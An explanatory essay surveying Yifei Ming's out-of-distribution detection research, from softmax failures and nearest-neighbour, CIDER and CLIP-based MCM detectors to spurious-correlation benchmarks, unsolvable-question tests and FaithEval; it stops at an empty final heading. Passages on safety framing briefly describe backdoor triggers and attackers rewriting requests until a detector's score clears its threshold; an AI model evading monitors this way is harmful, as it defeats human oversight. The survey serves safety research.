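# Yifei Ming's Out-of-Distribution Detection Research and Its Place in Machine Learning Safety

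## Why machine learning safety needs detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is the branch of machine learning that studies how to recognise inputs unlike those a model's designers prepared it for. A classifier that sorts chest X-rays into five diseases will sooner or later receive an X-ray showing a sixth, and a detector should flag that image before a doctor acts on the classifier's answer. Yifei Ming worked on such detectors as a doctoral student in Yixuan (Sharon) Li's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and is now a research scientist at Salesforce AI Research. Most of this work aims to make image classifiers, and more recently language models, more reliable. It also counts as safety research, because people can intervene only if they learn in time that a system is handling inputs it wasn't prepared for.

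### Confident answers about new things

An image classifier usually has to choose from a fixed list of labels, even when none of them fits. The network computes one number for each label. A function called softmax raises e to the power of each number and divides each result by their sum. The outputs are positive and add up to 1, so people read them as probabilities. Suppose the labels are cat, dog and truck, and a photograph of a fox produces the numbers 2, 6 and 0. Softmax turns these into roughly 0.02, 0.98 and 0.002, and the classifier reports a dog with 98% confidence.

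That 98% is only a comparison among the three labels. A fox looks far more like a dog than like a truck, and the list has no entry for "none of these". Subtracting 10 from each of softmax's three inputs would make the evidence for every label much weaker, but softmax would still return 98% for dog.

In *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, another doctoral thesis from Li's group, Du (2025) traces this problem to empirical risk minimisation, the standard method of training a network to make as few errors as possible on its training examples. Training does not penalise mistakes on any other input, so the network's boundaries between labels extend into regions where it had no examples. Du describes an object detector trained on driving scenes that confidently labels a helicopter as one of the road objects it was trained to recognise.

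### What counts as unfamiliar

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to the classes or data a model was trained or set up for, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Ming's doctoral thesis, *Towards Reliable Foundation Models in the Open World* (2024), which collects much of this work, uses a stricter test for classifiers, under which an input is OOD when its true class is not among the ID labels. For large models already trained on web-scale data, Ming takes those labels from the task at hand, regardless of what the model was trained on earlier. If the task is to tell cats from dogs, a fox is OOD even if the model's training data included thousands of foxes.

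Ming uses the example of a social media filter for offensive language to distinguish two of the ways inputs can drift from the training data. Engineers train the filter on common offensive expressions, but internet slang then changes. A new word for an old insult is a covariate shift, because the input looks different but its correct label stays the same. The filter should still catch the word, an ability researchers call OOD generalisation. In Ming's account, a new meme format that combines picture and text to make an offensive point is a semantic shift, a change in what the input is. The filter has no correct label for it, so the best it can do is flag it as unfamiliar, which is the task of OOD detection.

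If the filter has only two labels, offensive and acceptable, then the meme has a correct label and the shift is covariate, not semantic. The shift is semantic only if the labels name particular kinds of offensive content and the meme fits none of them. So whether an input is OOD depends partly on how people chose the labels, and Ming concedes that the literature often leaves the definition vague.

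### A score and a threshold

The detectors in this literature share one simple form. A function S computes a score for each input x, with higher scores for more familiar inputs, and the rule is:

accept x if S(x) ≥ λ; otherwise flag it as OOD.

If the rule accepts the input, the system uses the classifier's label. Otherwise, it does something more cautious, such as asking a person. Engineers usually set the threshold λ so that the rule accepts 95% of ID inputs. This requires only ID data, which helps because nobody can collect a sample of everything a model might encounter. Choosing S is harder, because the classifier's own confidence, an obvious candidate, would give the fox a high score of 0.98.

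Researchers use two numbers to measure how well a score works. One is FPR95, the percentage of OOD inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold λ is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. For example, suppose a detector scores 20 photographs of cats and dogs, which are ID, and 10 of foxes, which are OOD. If 19 of the cats and dogs score 0.6 or more, λ = 0.6 accepts 95% of them. If three foxes also score 0.6 or more, the FPR95 is 30%. A lower FPR95 is better. FPR stands for "false positive rate", which can mislead because "positive" here means ID, so a false positive is a fox that the detector accepts. With λ set this way, the detector always flags 5% of the cats and dogs by mistake.

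AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect. For example, ID scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and OOD scores of 0.6 and 0.3 make six pairs. The ID score is higher in five of them, so AUROC is about 83%.

A detector can do fairly well on AUROC and very badly on FPR95. If 18 of the 20 cats and dogs score above every fox and the other two score below every fox, AUROC is 90%. But a threshold that accepts 19 of the 20 has to be below every fox's score, so the detector accepts all the foxes and FPR95 is 100%.

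### Why safety researchers want an alarm

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), then at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, made the fullest early case for treating this as a safety problem in their roadmap, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. They defined ML safety as research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and on rare, extreme events. They divided it into four areas. Robustness means withstanding hazards, whether rare events or deliberate attacks, and monitoring means identifying them. Alignment means steering systems towards human values that are hard to specify. Systemic safety covers the wider setting in which people run these systems, including its defences against cyberattack.

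Hendrycks and colleagues place anomaly detection, their broader term for spotting unusual inputs and events, under monitoring. Robustness helps a driving system read a stop sign that is tilted or half hidden, while monitoring alerts a human when the system cannot cope. They group anomaly detection with two other aids for human overseers: model outputs that accurately convey uncertainty, and methods for finding hidden functions such as backdoors, which make a model misbehave when an attacker supplies a secret trigger.

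They had two uses in mind, and one was to warn operators. They expected that organisations like those that run nuclear power plants and air traffic control might come to run powerful AI systems, and such organisations depend on early signs of trouble. They therefore wanted detectors that catch most anomalies and raise few false alarms, because operators start to ignore alarms that are too often false. The usual convention in OOD research fits this aim poorly, because it sets the threshold so that 95% of ordinary inputs pass and the remaining one in twenty set off false alarms.

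These detectors could also catch misuse. People who want to use an AI system for social manipulation, weapons research or cyberattacks have a reason to try new methods, since defenders can already recognise the old ones. A detector that responds to unfamiliar inputs could trigger a fail-safe and pass the case to a human.

This second argument is the weaker of the two, because many unusual requests are harmless and a familiar attack may still work. Hendrycks and colleagues recognized part of this problem and called for methods that separate negligible anomalies from hazardous ones. They also warned that attackers may use machine learning to evade detectors. Unlike inputs that are unfamiliar by chance, attackers can adapt to a detector by rewriting a request until its score clears the threshold.

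They saw one "central challenge" behind both uses, which is to find representations that work for anomalies nobody has seen before. A representation, or embedding, is the list of numbers a model uses to represent an input, and it can be treated as a point in space. Training a network to classify cats and dogs rewards it for keeping whatever separates the two. The network may discard the details that would identify a fox, and a score computed from what remains cannot recover them. As a symptom of this problem, the authors noted that detectors for large-scale images in 2021 still could not reliably flag new kinds of random noise.

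### The programme of Li's group

Li's research begins from an objection to the closed-world assumption, which holds that the data a model receives in use will come from the same distribution as its training data. She told L&S Magazine, a University of Wisconsin publication, in spring 2024 that she wants a model to abstain when it encounters something it does not know. At first, many researchers were trying to raise accuracy by tenths of a percentage point on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and some openly questioned whether inputs outside its categories were a problem worth solving. According to the magazine, error on a simple image task has since fallen from 50% to under 5%. Li considered language models much harder, partly because companies often keep their training data private, and outsiders struggle to establish what a model does not know without it.

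Sharon Li later received recognition, some of it framed in terms of safety. MIT Technology Review's short biography, *Sharon Li*, describes OOD detection as an "AI safety feature" and reports that Google set up a team to build it into products. Schmidt Sciences' *Sharon Li* lists her in a research programme on trustworthy AI. Li is now an associate professor and describes her subject as the foundations of safe and reliable AI systems.

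Li's most direct statement on the larger stakes appears, undated, on the Future of Life Institute's *Sharon Li* page. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked why she cares about AI existential safety, which usually means safety from human extinction or a comparable disaster caused by AI. Li answered that labelling an OOD input as a known class "can be catastrophic", and gave the example of a medical system that causes mistreatment when it encounters a disease missing from its training set. She also named transport, finance and healthcare as fields that stand to benefit. Her answer is about reliability in deployment. It does not discuss AI systems that escape human control or explain how the two are connected.

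The group's papers, listed by year in Li's *Publications and Preprints*, follow several lines of research that overlap in time. The first computes scores from the outputs and internal activity of an already trained classifier, as in ReAct (2021) and DICE (2022). The second measures how far an input's embedding is from those of familiar data, as in the 2022 nearest-neighbour detector and CIDER (2023), both of which Ming worked on. The third, which includes VOS (2022) and NPOS (2023), generates artificial outliers and trains the model to tell them apart from real data. The latest covers language models, with methods for detecting hallucinations (fluent but false statements), catching malicious prompts and cleaning the human feedback data used in alignment training.

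Du explains why anyone would go to the trouble of inventing outliers. The goal, in Du's formulation, is to minimise

R(accuracy) + α · R(reliability),

where the first term measures errors on known classes, the second measures failures to tell ID from OOD, and α sets how much the second matters. Computing the second term takes examples with the label OOD, and collecting those is expensive because the space of possible unknowns is so large. Synthetic outliers stand in for them. Du also draws on unlabelled data from deployment, where familiar and unfamiliar inputs arrive mixed in unknown proportions.

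Hallucination detection differs from out-of-distribution detection more than their shared mathematics suggests. Du again frames the problem as a yes-or-no decision, but the detector now classifies a prompt together with the model's reply, and truthful pairs take the place of familiar inputs. A model can make false statements about subjects that appear often in its training data, and a detector of unfamiliar prompts would miss them.

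### Ming's part in it

Ming defended the thesis on 16 May 2024, with Li as advisor. It covers both detection and generalisation, and most of its chapters study how the arrangement of embeddings affects them. In the abstract, Ming motivates the work by citing the "inherent safety risks" of foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then use for many tasks. Ming names financial services, autonomous driving and medical diagnosis as areas where those risks could cause serious harm. Later in the thesis, Ming calls the OOD detector a "safeguard" for the classification model.

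Ming interned at Adobe in 2022, working on OOD robustness for documents, and at Microsoft Research in 2023, working on spatial and mathematical reasoning in models that handle both images and text. Ming joined Salesforce in May 2024, the month of the defence. The research has since shifted, and Ming's personal page lists the current focus as trustworthy AI and agentic systems, in which language models use tools and work through many steps.

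Some of Ming's newer papers stay close to the earlier theme. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models stay faithful to the documents they are given. *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which Ming and Li co-authored, tests whether models that read images withhold an answer when a multiple-choice question has no correct option. *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (Liu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) departs further by turning to agents. It introduces small programs that monitor an agent and correct its next action when it is about to repeat a known kind of mistake. Unlike an OOD detector, which is meant for the unfamiliar, these programs respond to failures that have happened before. The paper dates from May 2026 and lists Ming's affiliation as Salesforce AI Research.

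The broadest account of Ming's aims is on an earlier personal page, where Ming expresses an interest in reliable machine learning "that aligns with human values" and asks how to ensure that such systems perform reliably in the real world. Ming does not discuss existential risk or the control of advanced AI on either page, and the thesis introduction covers only failures in particular applications. Li's answer to the Future of Life Institute and the roadmap by Hendrycks and colleagues are evidence of their writers' views, not of Ming's.

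## How the detectors work, from image classifiers to foundation models

Most of the detectors Ming worked on measure how far an input's embedding lies from points that represent familiar things. Ming and others in Li's group began with embeddings from trained classifiers, then trained networks to make the embeddings of unfamiliar inputs easier to separate from those of familiar ones. They also used CLIP, a 2021 model that places images and their descriptions near each other in one embedding space.

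### Distance to familiar examples

Earlier distance-based detectors treated each class as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud of points and measured a new point's distance from the nearest cloud's centre. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) ran a statistical test for this shape, and the class embeddings failed it. The team therefore dropped the Gaussian assumption and compared each new input directly with the training examples.

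Their detector takes the embedding φ(x) from the layer just before the classifier's output and divides it by its own length:

z = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖

The detector then measures the distance from z to every training example's embedding, scaled the same way, and finds the k-th smallest distance, r_k(z). The score is −r_k(z), and the threshold λ works as before. For ImageNet-1k, the version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes, k was 1,000.

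Dividing by length matters because familiar inputs tend to have longer embeddings than unfamiliar ones, and long embeddings can be far apart even when they point in nearly the same direction. Suppose a training photograph of a dog has the embedding (10, 0), a new dog has (14, 2) and a fox has (7, 3). The fox is 4.2 from the training photograph, slightly closer than the new dog at 4.5. After each embedding is divided by its length, the new dog is 0.14 away and the fox is 0.40 away. In the ImageNet experiments, this step lowered FPR95 by 61 percentage points.

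Sun and colleagues tested the detector on four sets of unfamiliar images: nature photographs, textures and two collections of scenes. They used a network trained with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls embeddings of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. The average FPR95 was 38.47%, compared with 63.24% for a Gaussian method on the same network. Keeping only a random 1% of the training images, about ten per class, raised the average FPR95 by less than one point.

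The result depended heavily on the embedding. With a conventionally trained network, FPR95 rose to 54.68%. AUROC was 84.37%, below the 86.17% of the energy score, a simpler method that takes the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the classifier's outputs. Even with the better network, FPR95 varied widely around its average, from 15.55% on textures to 59.15% on one of the scene collections.

Sun and colleagues also proved that their rule matches the best possible decision given the estimated density of familiar data. The proof assumes that unfamiliar inputs are equally likely to fall anywhere outside the dense regions, but fox images tend to land near the dog images, at a distance that depends on how the network was trained.

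### Training the embedding to leave gaps

In *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2022), Ming, Sun and colleagues therefore changed the training. Their method, CIDER, also scales every embedding to length 1, so all embeddings lie on the surface of a sphere. Each class c has a prototype μ_c on the same sphere, which is a running average of that class's embeddings. The dot product z·μ_c of an embedding z and a prototype is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles.

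CIDER minimises two losses together. The compactness loss pulls each image towards the prototype of its own class:

L_comp = −(1/N) Σ_i log [ exp(z_i·μ_c(i) / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_i·μ_j / τ) ]

Here N is the number of training images, c(i) is the class of image i, and the temperature τ controls how sharply differences in angle count. The dispersion loss pushes the prototypes of the C classes away from one another:

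L_dis = (1/C) Σ_i log [ (1/(C−1)) Σ_(j≠i) exp(μ_i·μ_j / τ) ]

The total is L_dis plus a multiple of L_comp, by default 2.

A classifier can tell cats from dogs without a wide gap between them, but a detector needs the gap because, Ming and colleagues argue, unfamiliar inputs usually land between familiar classes. If the cat and dog prototypes are 60 degrees apart, a fox halfway between them is 30 degrees from each. It is then hard to distinguish from an unusual dog, since images in their experiments lay about 21 degrees from their own prototype on average. If the prototypes are 90 degrees apart, the fox is 45 degrees from each and easier to distinguish. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, CIDER increased the average angle between prototypes to 87.5 degrees, from 75.5 under supervised contrastive learning.

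CIFAR-100, with 100 classes, is a harder test. CIDER combined with the nearest-neighbour score had an average FPR95 of 46.89%, compared with 60.22% for the same score after supervised contrastive learning. The gain in AUROC was much smaller, from 86.14% to 87.67%. Much of the improvement came from one set of scene photographs, LSUN, where FPR95 fell from 48.99% to 16.16%. On Places365, another set of scene photographs, it stayed at about 80%.

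Ming and colleagues also trained networks with each loss separately:

| Training loss | Average AUROC | Accuracy on familiar classes |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness only | 85.67% | 75.19% |
| Dispersion only | 54.06% | 2.03% |
| Both | 87.67% | 75.35% |

Dispersion alone fails because nothing ties an image to the prototype of its class. Ming and colleagues conclude that wide gaps between classes are the key to strong detection, but their results don't support a claim that strong. Adding dispersion raised AUROC by two points on average but lowered it on two of the five test sets, including Places365, where it fell from 79.63% to 73.43%.

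Another option is to include outliers in the network's training data. POEM (*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Posterior Sampling*), a 2022 method by Ming, Ying Fan and Li, chooses the outliers most useful for training.

### Class names as prototypes

All these methods need a network trained on labelled examples of the familiar classes, and the network usually has to be retrained for a new set of classes. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022) avoided this in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* by using CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text. Its developers had trained the encoders on 400 million image-text pairs so that an image's embedding lies close to that of its description.

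Their method, Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), starts from a list of class names. It puts each name into a sentence such as "this is a photo of a dog", and CLIP's text encoder turns the sentence into an embedding, which serves as the prototype for that class. For a new image x, MCM computes the cosine similarity s_i between the image's embedding and each of the K prototypes. It passes the similarities through a softmax and takes the largest value:

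S(x) = max_i [ exp(s_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j / τ) ]

If the score is above the threshold, the system labels the image with the closest class name. MCM needs no training images, so a new task requires only a new list of class names.

Softmax may seem a strange choice, since it was softmax that reported the fox as a dog with 98% confidence. Suppose that the list has three names and that a familiar image has similarities of 0.25, 0.15 and 0.15. An unfamiliar image has 0.26, 0.25 and 0.25. Judged by the largest similarity, the unfamiliar image looks more familiar. At temperature 1, softmax gives:

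familiar: e^0.25 / (e^0.25 + e^0.15 + e^0.15) ≈ 0.356

unfamiliar: e^0.26 / (e^0.26 + e^0.25 + e^0.25) ≈ 0.336

Softmax reverses the order because it depends only on the gaps between similarities. The familiar image matches one name much better than the others, while the unfamiliar image matches all three about equally. According to Ming and colleagues, CLIP's similarities for unfamiliar images are typically nearly uniform across the class names. In an ordinary classifier, by contrast, training has already pushed one label's number far above the rest, and softmax exaggerates a gap that was already too large.

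Ming and colleagues also prove a limited guarantee for softmax. If all but the largest of an unfamiliar image's similarities to the class names are close together, then using softmax at a high enough temperature wrongly accepts no more unfamiliar images than using the largest similarity directly. For one pair of datasets, they estimated that any temperature above about 0.65 would be high enough, and they used 1 in most experiments.

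The guarantee compares softmax only with the raw maximum, and softmax still depends only on the differences between similarities. A fox with a similarity of 0.20 to "dog" and 0.10 to each of the other two names would also score 0.356, the same as the familiar image, even though the fox's best match is weaker.

### How well MCM worked

MCM had an FPR95 of 0.08% when the familiar data was Stanford Cars, a set of photographs labelled by car model. The unfamiliar images were again nature photographs, scenes and textures, so the task was mostly to tell cars from things that look nothing like cars. The raw maximum similarity did just as well, at 0.07%.

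More varied classes made the task harder. With the smaller of two CLIP models, MCM's FPR95 was 0.33% for ten ImageNet classes, 32.58% for 100 and 42.74% for all 1,000. Softmax helped, since using the raw maximum instead gave an FPR95 of 69.08% on the full set. With the larger CLIP model, MCM's FPR95 fell to 38.17%. The table compares MCM with other detectors on ImageNet-1k, using the same four sources of unfamiliar images.

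| Detector | Trained on labelled ImageNet images? | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM, larger CLIP | No | 38.17% | 91.49% |
| Nearest neighbours, contrastive network | Yes | 38.47% | 90.91% |
| Softmax confidence, larger CLIP with a trained output layer | Yes | 53.71% | 85.68% |
| Energy score, larger CLIP with a trained output layer | Yes | 29.42% | 93.50% |

MCM roughly matched the nearest-neighbour detector without any labelled images, though the underlying networks differ too much for a clean comparison. MCM did much better than softmax confidence on the fine-tuned CLIP, which is the result Ming and colleagues emphasise, but the energy score on the same model beat MCM by almost nine points of FPR95. A team with labelled images and a stable list of classes would have done better to use those labels. MCM is more useful when labels are scarce or the list of classes keeps changing.

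MCM also did well on a test with closely related classes, such as wolves and dogs. With ten ImageNet classes as familiar data and 20 similar ones as unfamiliar data, its FPR95 was 5.00%, compared with 78.32% for a Gaussian method that used only CLIP's image embeddings. Text prototypes seem to help when two things look alike but have different names, at least when the list of classes is short.

In all these results, OOD still means outside the listed class names, regardless of what CLIP saw in training. MCM flags images that match the list poorly, but its score, high or low, doesn't show whether CLIP knows enough to handle an image competently. This makes MCM better suited to enforcing the scope of a task than to warning that a foundation model has reached the limits of its knowledge.

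### Fine-tuning and later methods

Developers often adapt CLIP to a task with a few labelled images per class, which could plausibly damage its ability to recognize images that belong to none of those classes. Ming examines this possibility in chapter 6 of the thesis. Prompt learning, one such method, leaves CLIP unchanged and replaces the hand-written words around each class name with numbers learned from the labelled images.

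When the familiar classes were narrow and unlike the unfamiliar images, CLIP was nearly perfect before adaptation and stayed competitive afterwards. On Caltech-101, which has more diverse categories, prompt learning clearly beat the unadapted model. For most kinds of adaptation, conventional softmax confidence did much worse as a score than MCM or the raw maximum similarity. Together with the ImageNet comparison, this suggests that fine-tuning does not have to harm detection, but a badly chosen score can miss unfamiliar images that the embedding still separates from familiar ones.

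Later researchers have mostly built on MCM. Miyai, Yang and colleagues, including Ming, call it a crucial baseline in their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), which appeared in a journal in 2025. One extension, GL-MCM, adds a score for local regions of the image. LoCoOp treats the parts of training images that don't show the labelled object as examples of unfamiliar input.

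Other methods give CLIP names for what an unfamiliar image might be. NegLabel picks words from a large vocabulary that are far in meaning from the familiar classes, and EOE has a language model suggest names. If an image matches one of these names better than any familiar class, that is evidence that the image is unfamiliar. This addresses the fox problem, since CLIP can now match a fox to "fox" instead of "dog". But these methods depend on good guesses about what might appear. MCM doesn't need such guesses, and its score is easier to interpret.

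### When the model can decline to answer

The survey then covers large vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. Such a model has no fixed list of labels, and its developers may have trained it on almost everything, so few inputs can be described as "outside the training classes". Miyai and colleagues look for a mismatch between the parts of the input, such as an image paired with a question about something else. They write that OOD detection has "evolved into a new task", called Unsolvable Problem Detection. Several of them had proposed that task a few months earlier, so their claim is better read as an argument for a new direction than as a neutral report on the field.

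Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, built 2,095 unsolvable questions from an existing multiple-choice test. They removed the correct option from 820, which is like asking the colour of a yellow taxi and offering only red, green and blue. Another 919 had answer options from an unrelated question, and 356 paired the question with the wrong image. A model passed only if it answered the original question correctly and declined the unsolvable version, so it could not do well by refusing everything.

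Models that did well on ordinary questions often failed on unsolvable ones. GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model at the time, answered 80.0% of the original questions in the missing-answer set correctly, but got both the original and the unsolvable version right only 49.0% of the time. For LLaVA-1.5, an open model, those scores were 74.4% and 0.6%. Telling models to answer "none of the above" when every option was wrong helped several of them, but CogVLM, another open model, then gave that answer to most of the solvable questions too. OOD detectors face the same trade-off between missed outliers and false alarms, but engineers can adjust a detector's threshold, and a prompt has no equivalent setting.

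In the conference version of *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2025) still found that most models struggled. Reasoning step by step and checking their own answers helped the models that were weak in language rather than vision. Many newer models reason this way by default, so the 2024 scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

Ming's FaithEval benchmark concerns systems that search for relevant text and hand it to a language model along with the user's question. That text may be incomplete or wrong. Ming and colleagues wrote about 4,900 problems of three kinds:

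- In 2,400 problems, the text lacks the answer. It might give commuting figures for 2015 when the question is about 2009, and the model should reply "unknown".
- In 1,500, documents disagree, for example about the name of the tiger in *Life of Pi*. The model should reply "conflict".
- In 1,000, the text supports a false claim, such as that wood is magnetic. The model should answer as the text does.

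The researchers tested 18 chat models available by September 2024 and told them to use only the text provided. Larger models were not reliably more faithful to it. Among the best models from each developer, combined accuracy ranged from 30.3% to 76.8%.

Problems with missing or conflicting answers resemble OOD detection, because the model has to detect that the input doesn't support an ordinary answer. Problems with false claims are scored in almost the opposite way. A model loses the point if it answers that wood isn't magnetic, though a user might be glad of the warning. Following the text is right for questions about a novel or a company's internal rules, but dangerous if someone has planted a false document. A high combined score on FaithEval is therefore good evidence that a model follows its sources, but much weaker evidence that it would detect an error in them.

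## What the benchmarks measure and what they miss

An OOD detection benchmark usually consists of two existing datasets. Researchers treat one as ID and the other as OOD, then measure how well a detector's score separates their images. This requires no new labels, but the two datasets differ in many ways besides their classes. Suppose every cat and dog in the ID set is indoors and every fox in the OOD set is in a grassy field. A detector that responds only to grass would have a perfect AUROC, but it would mistake a dog in a park for OOD and a fox in a kitchen for ID.

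### When the background is familiar

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied this problem by separating two kinds of features in an image:

x = τ(z_inv, z_e)

The invariant features z_inv, such as the shape of a bird's beak, determine the label. The environmental features z_e, such as water behind the bird, often accompany a label without defining it. The function τ represents the process that turns both into pixels. An OOD image lacks the invariant features of every known class, but it may still have familiar environmental features. Ming and colleagues call such an image spurious OOD. For a classifier that sorts waterbirds from landbirds, a boat on a lake is spurious OOD. A cat indoors is non-spurious OOD, the kind that most benchmarks contain.

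Their main experiment used Waterbirds, a dataset that places photographed birds on separate photographs of water or land. They could therefore set r, the share of waterbirds that appear on water and of landbirds that appear on land. At r = 0.5, the background does not predict the label. They trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier, at three values of r and used the energy score as the detector. The spurious OOD images were photographs of land and water, and the non-spurious ones were images of house numbers and two collections of scenes.

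| Correlation r in training | FPR95, spurious OOD | FPR95, non-spurious OOD (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.89% | 19.20% |
| 0.7 | 74.22% | 37.35% |
| 0.9 | 74.39% | 51.32% |

Spurious images were harder at every setting, and the classifier labelled 93.9% of those with water as waterbirds. But the correlation can't fully explain this, because the detector accepted about 60% of the spurious images even at r = 0.5. One likely reason is that the Waterbirds backgrounds and the spurious test images both come from the Places collection. The 14-point rise in the first column is also only slightly larger than the variation between training runs. The rise was larger for non-spurious images, at 32 points, so a strong correlation in training can weaken a detector even on images that don't share the background.

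The second experiment used gender instead of backgrounds as the spurious feature. The classifier learned to tell grey hair from other hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where about 83% of the grey-haired people were men. The spurious OOD images were of bald men, who have neither kind of hair. The detector accepted 71.28% of these images, compared with 13.94% of the non-spurious ones, and the classifier labelled 86.5% of the bald men as grey-haired.

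Changing the score helped mostly with the easier, non-spurious images. On Waterbirds at r = 0.7, softmax confidence had an FPR95 of 47.53% on non-spurious images and 74.68% on spurious ones. A Gaussian distance between embeddings reduced the FPR95 to 0.80% on non-spurious images, but only to 69.35% on spurious ones. The problem would have looked solved if the test had included only the non-spurious images, which showed house numbers and scenes. The best of the five scores still accepted 58.25% of the spurious images, though only 4.33% on a simpler task with coloured digits.

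### Why confidence fails

Ming and colleagues also explained the failure mathematically. They assumed two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, with Gaussian features whose averages depend on the class. The averages of the environmental features also vary between environments, such as different photo locations. Under certain conditions on those averages, the environmental features always have a direction p that predicts the label equally well in every environment. A classifier can lower its error by using this shortcut. Methods designed to find features that hold across environments may also select it, because it holds in every training environment.

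Now take an image with no evidence for either class in its invariant features. If the classes are equally common, the classifier's confidence in class 1 is

P(y = 1 | x) = σ(2β p·z_e),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) and β measures the strength of the shortcut. With β = 1 and p·z_e = 2, the confidence is σ(4), or about 98%. A photograph of a lake with no bird in it could therefore get 98% for "waterbird". A classifier that ignored the background would give it 50%.

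The proof shows that such images can exist, but not how common they are, and it covers a classifier's confidence rather than distances between embeddings. The rest of the argument depends on the experiments. Ming reports in the thesis that several training methods designed to ignore unstable features did not significantly outperform ordinary training when tested on the images of bald men.

### CLIP on the same test

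In the 2022 paper that introduced MCM, Ming and colleagues repeated the Waterbirds test with CLIP. MCM, which scores an image by how clearly it matches one class name, had an FPR95 of 5.87%, compared with 39.57% for softmax confidence on a fine-tuned CLIP. They argue that fine-tuning taught the model to link birds with backgrounds, and that MCM avoids this because it involves no training on Waterbirds.

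The result shows that a pretrained embedding can separate a bird on a lake from a lake, so the earlier failure was not inevitable. It is weaker evidence for MCM in particular, because a Gaussian distance that used only CLIP's image embeddings did even better, at 2.21%. That method needed labelled bird images, but it shows that class names weren't necessary. Softmax confidence may also account for some of the 39.57%. On ImageNet-1k, the energy score had worked much better with the fine-tuned model, but the Waterbirds comparison doesn't include it.

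CLIP can still rely on backgrounds despite this result. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) shows an image that CLIP labels as a water ouzel, a kind of bird, by relying on the surrounding water. *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, but significantly worse when a class name was ambiguous or the image contained writing. Ambiguous names are a particular problem for MCM because it uses class names as its prototypes. If the task is to identify birds, an image of a construction crane could match "crane" and be accepted as in-distribution.

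### Documents from inside and outside the collection

OOD data can also be too easy to spot because it comes from an entirely different source. Chapter 8 of Ming's thesis, joint work with Jiuxiang Gu of Adobe and others, examines this problem using RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned documents in 16 categories. The team kept 12 categories as ID and used the other four (letters, forms, scientific reports and presentations) as "in-domain" OOD data. For "out-domain" OOD data, they used scientific posters and receipts from other datasets.

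The two kinds of test gave very different results for the same model. Before fine-tuning on the ID documents, a vision transformer (an image model) with a nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 97.13% on receipts but only 50.44% on the four held-out categories, which is no better than guessing. Fine-tuning raised the receipts figure by less than a point and the held-out figure to 89.40%. Adding more pretraining documents also helped models detect posters and receipts but did little for the held-out categories. A team that tested only on receipts could have concluded that fine-tuning was hardly worthwhile.

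Some of those receipts may not have been OOD. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of the collection, found that its "budget" category already contains receipts, and Ming's team had kept that category as ID. RVL-CDIP's creators never published definitions of their categories, so the team could not have known this. A detector that accepts a receipt as a budget document is scored as wrong, even though it may be right.

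*Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Performance on Document Image Classifiers* (Larson et al., 2022) tests classifiers on two kinds of shift. For covariate shift, it uses documents that belong to the classifiers' 16 categories but come from other sources, including recent digital documents. For semantic shift, it uses documents outside all 16 categories. Classifiers did substantially worse on both than on the original test set.

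### The wrong question

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that better benchmarks and scores will not fix the problem. (This Li is Yucen Lily Li of New York University, not Ming's advisor.) They mainly criticize detectors built on classifiers trained only on ID classes. These detectors measure either distance from the training embeddings or confidence about which label to assign, but OOD detection requires the probability that the input came from a different distribution.

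In one experiment, researchers trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks until it was 95% accurate, then showed it dogs. The embeddings of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, and a Gaussian distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%. Training had not rewarded the network for learning to tell dogs from cats. Detectors can also mistake in-distribution images for OOD ones. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a classifier can reasonably be unsure of the label. Confidence scores distinguished these photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60%.

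Li and colleagues tested whether larger networks trained on more varied data keep more detail. They trained what they call an oracle, a linear classifier that learns to separate ID from OOD embeddings using labelled examples of both. Real detectors don't have labelled examples of the unknown, so the oracle's remaining error estimates how much information the embeddings lack. Their hardest test used ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from a larger version of ImageNet in classes that do not overlap with the usual 1,000. Even with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's error was over 5%.

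They call this error irreducible, which is too strong, because the oracle was linear and a nonlinear detector might use differences that it missed. Still, the oracle was trained on examples of the images it was meant to catch, and that advantage is hard to make up for with a better formula.

Information that is present in an embedding can also be hard to use. When the Gaussian distance used only the directions in embedding space that best separated ID images from a particular OOD set, AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average across four models. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection of textures and nature photographs worse, so nobody could choose the best directions without knowing in advance what kind of OOD images would appear.

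### What outliers can and can't fix

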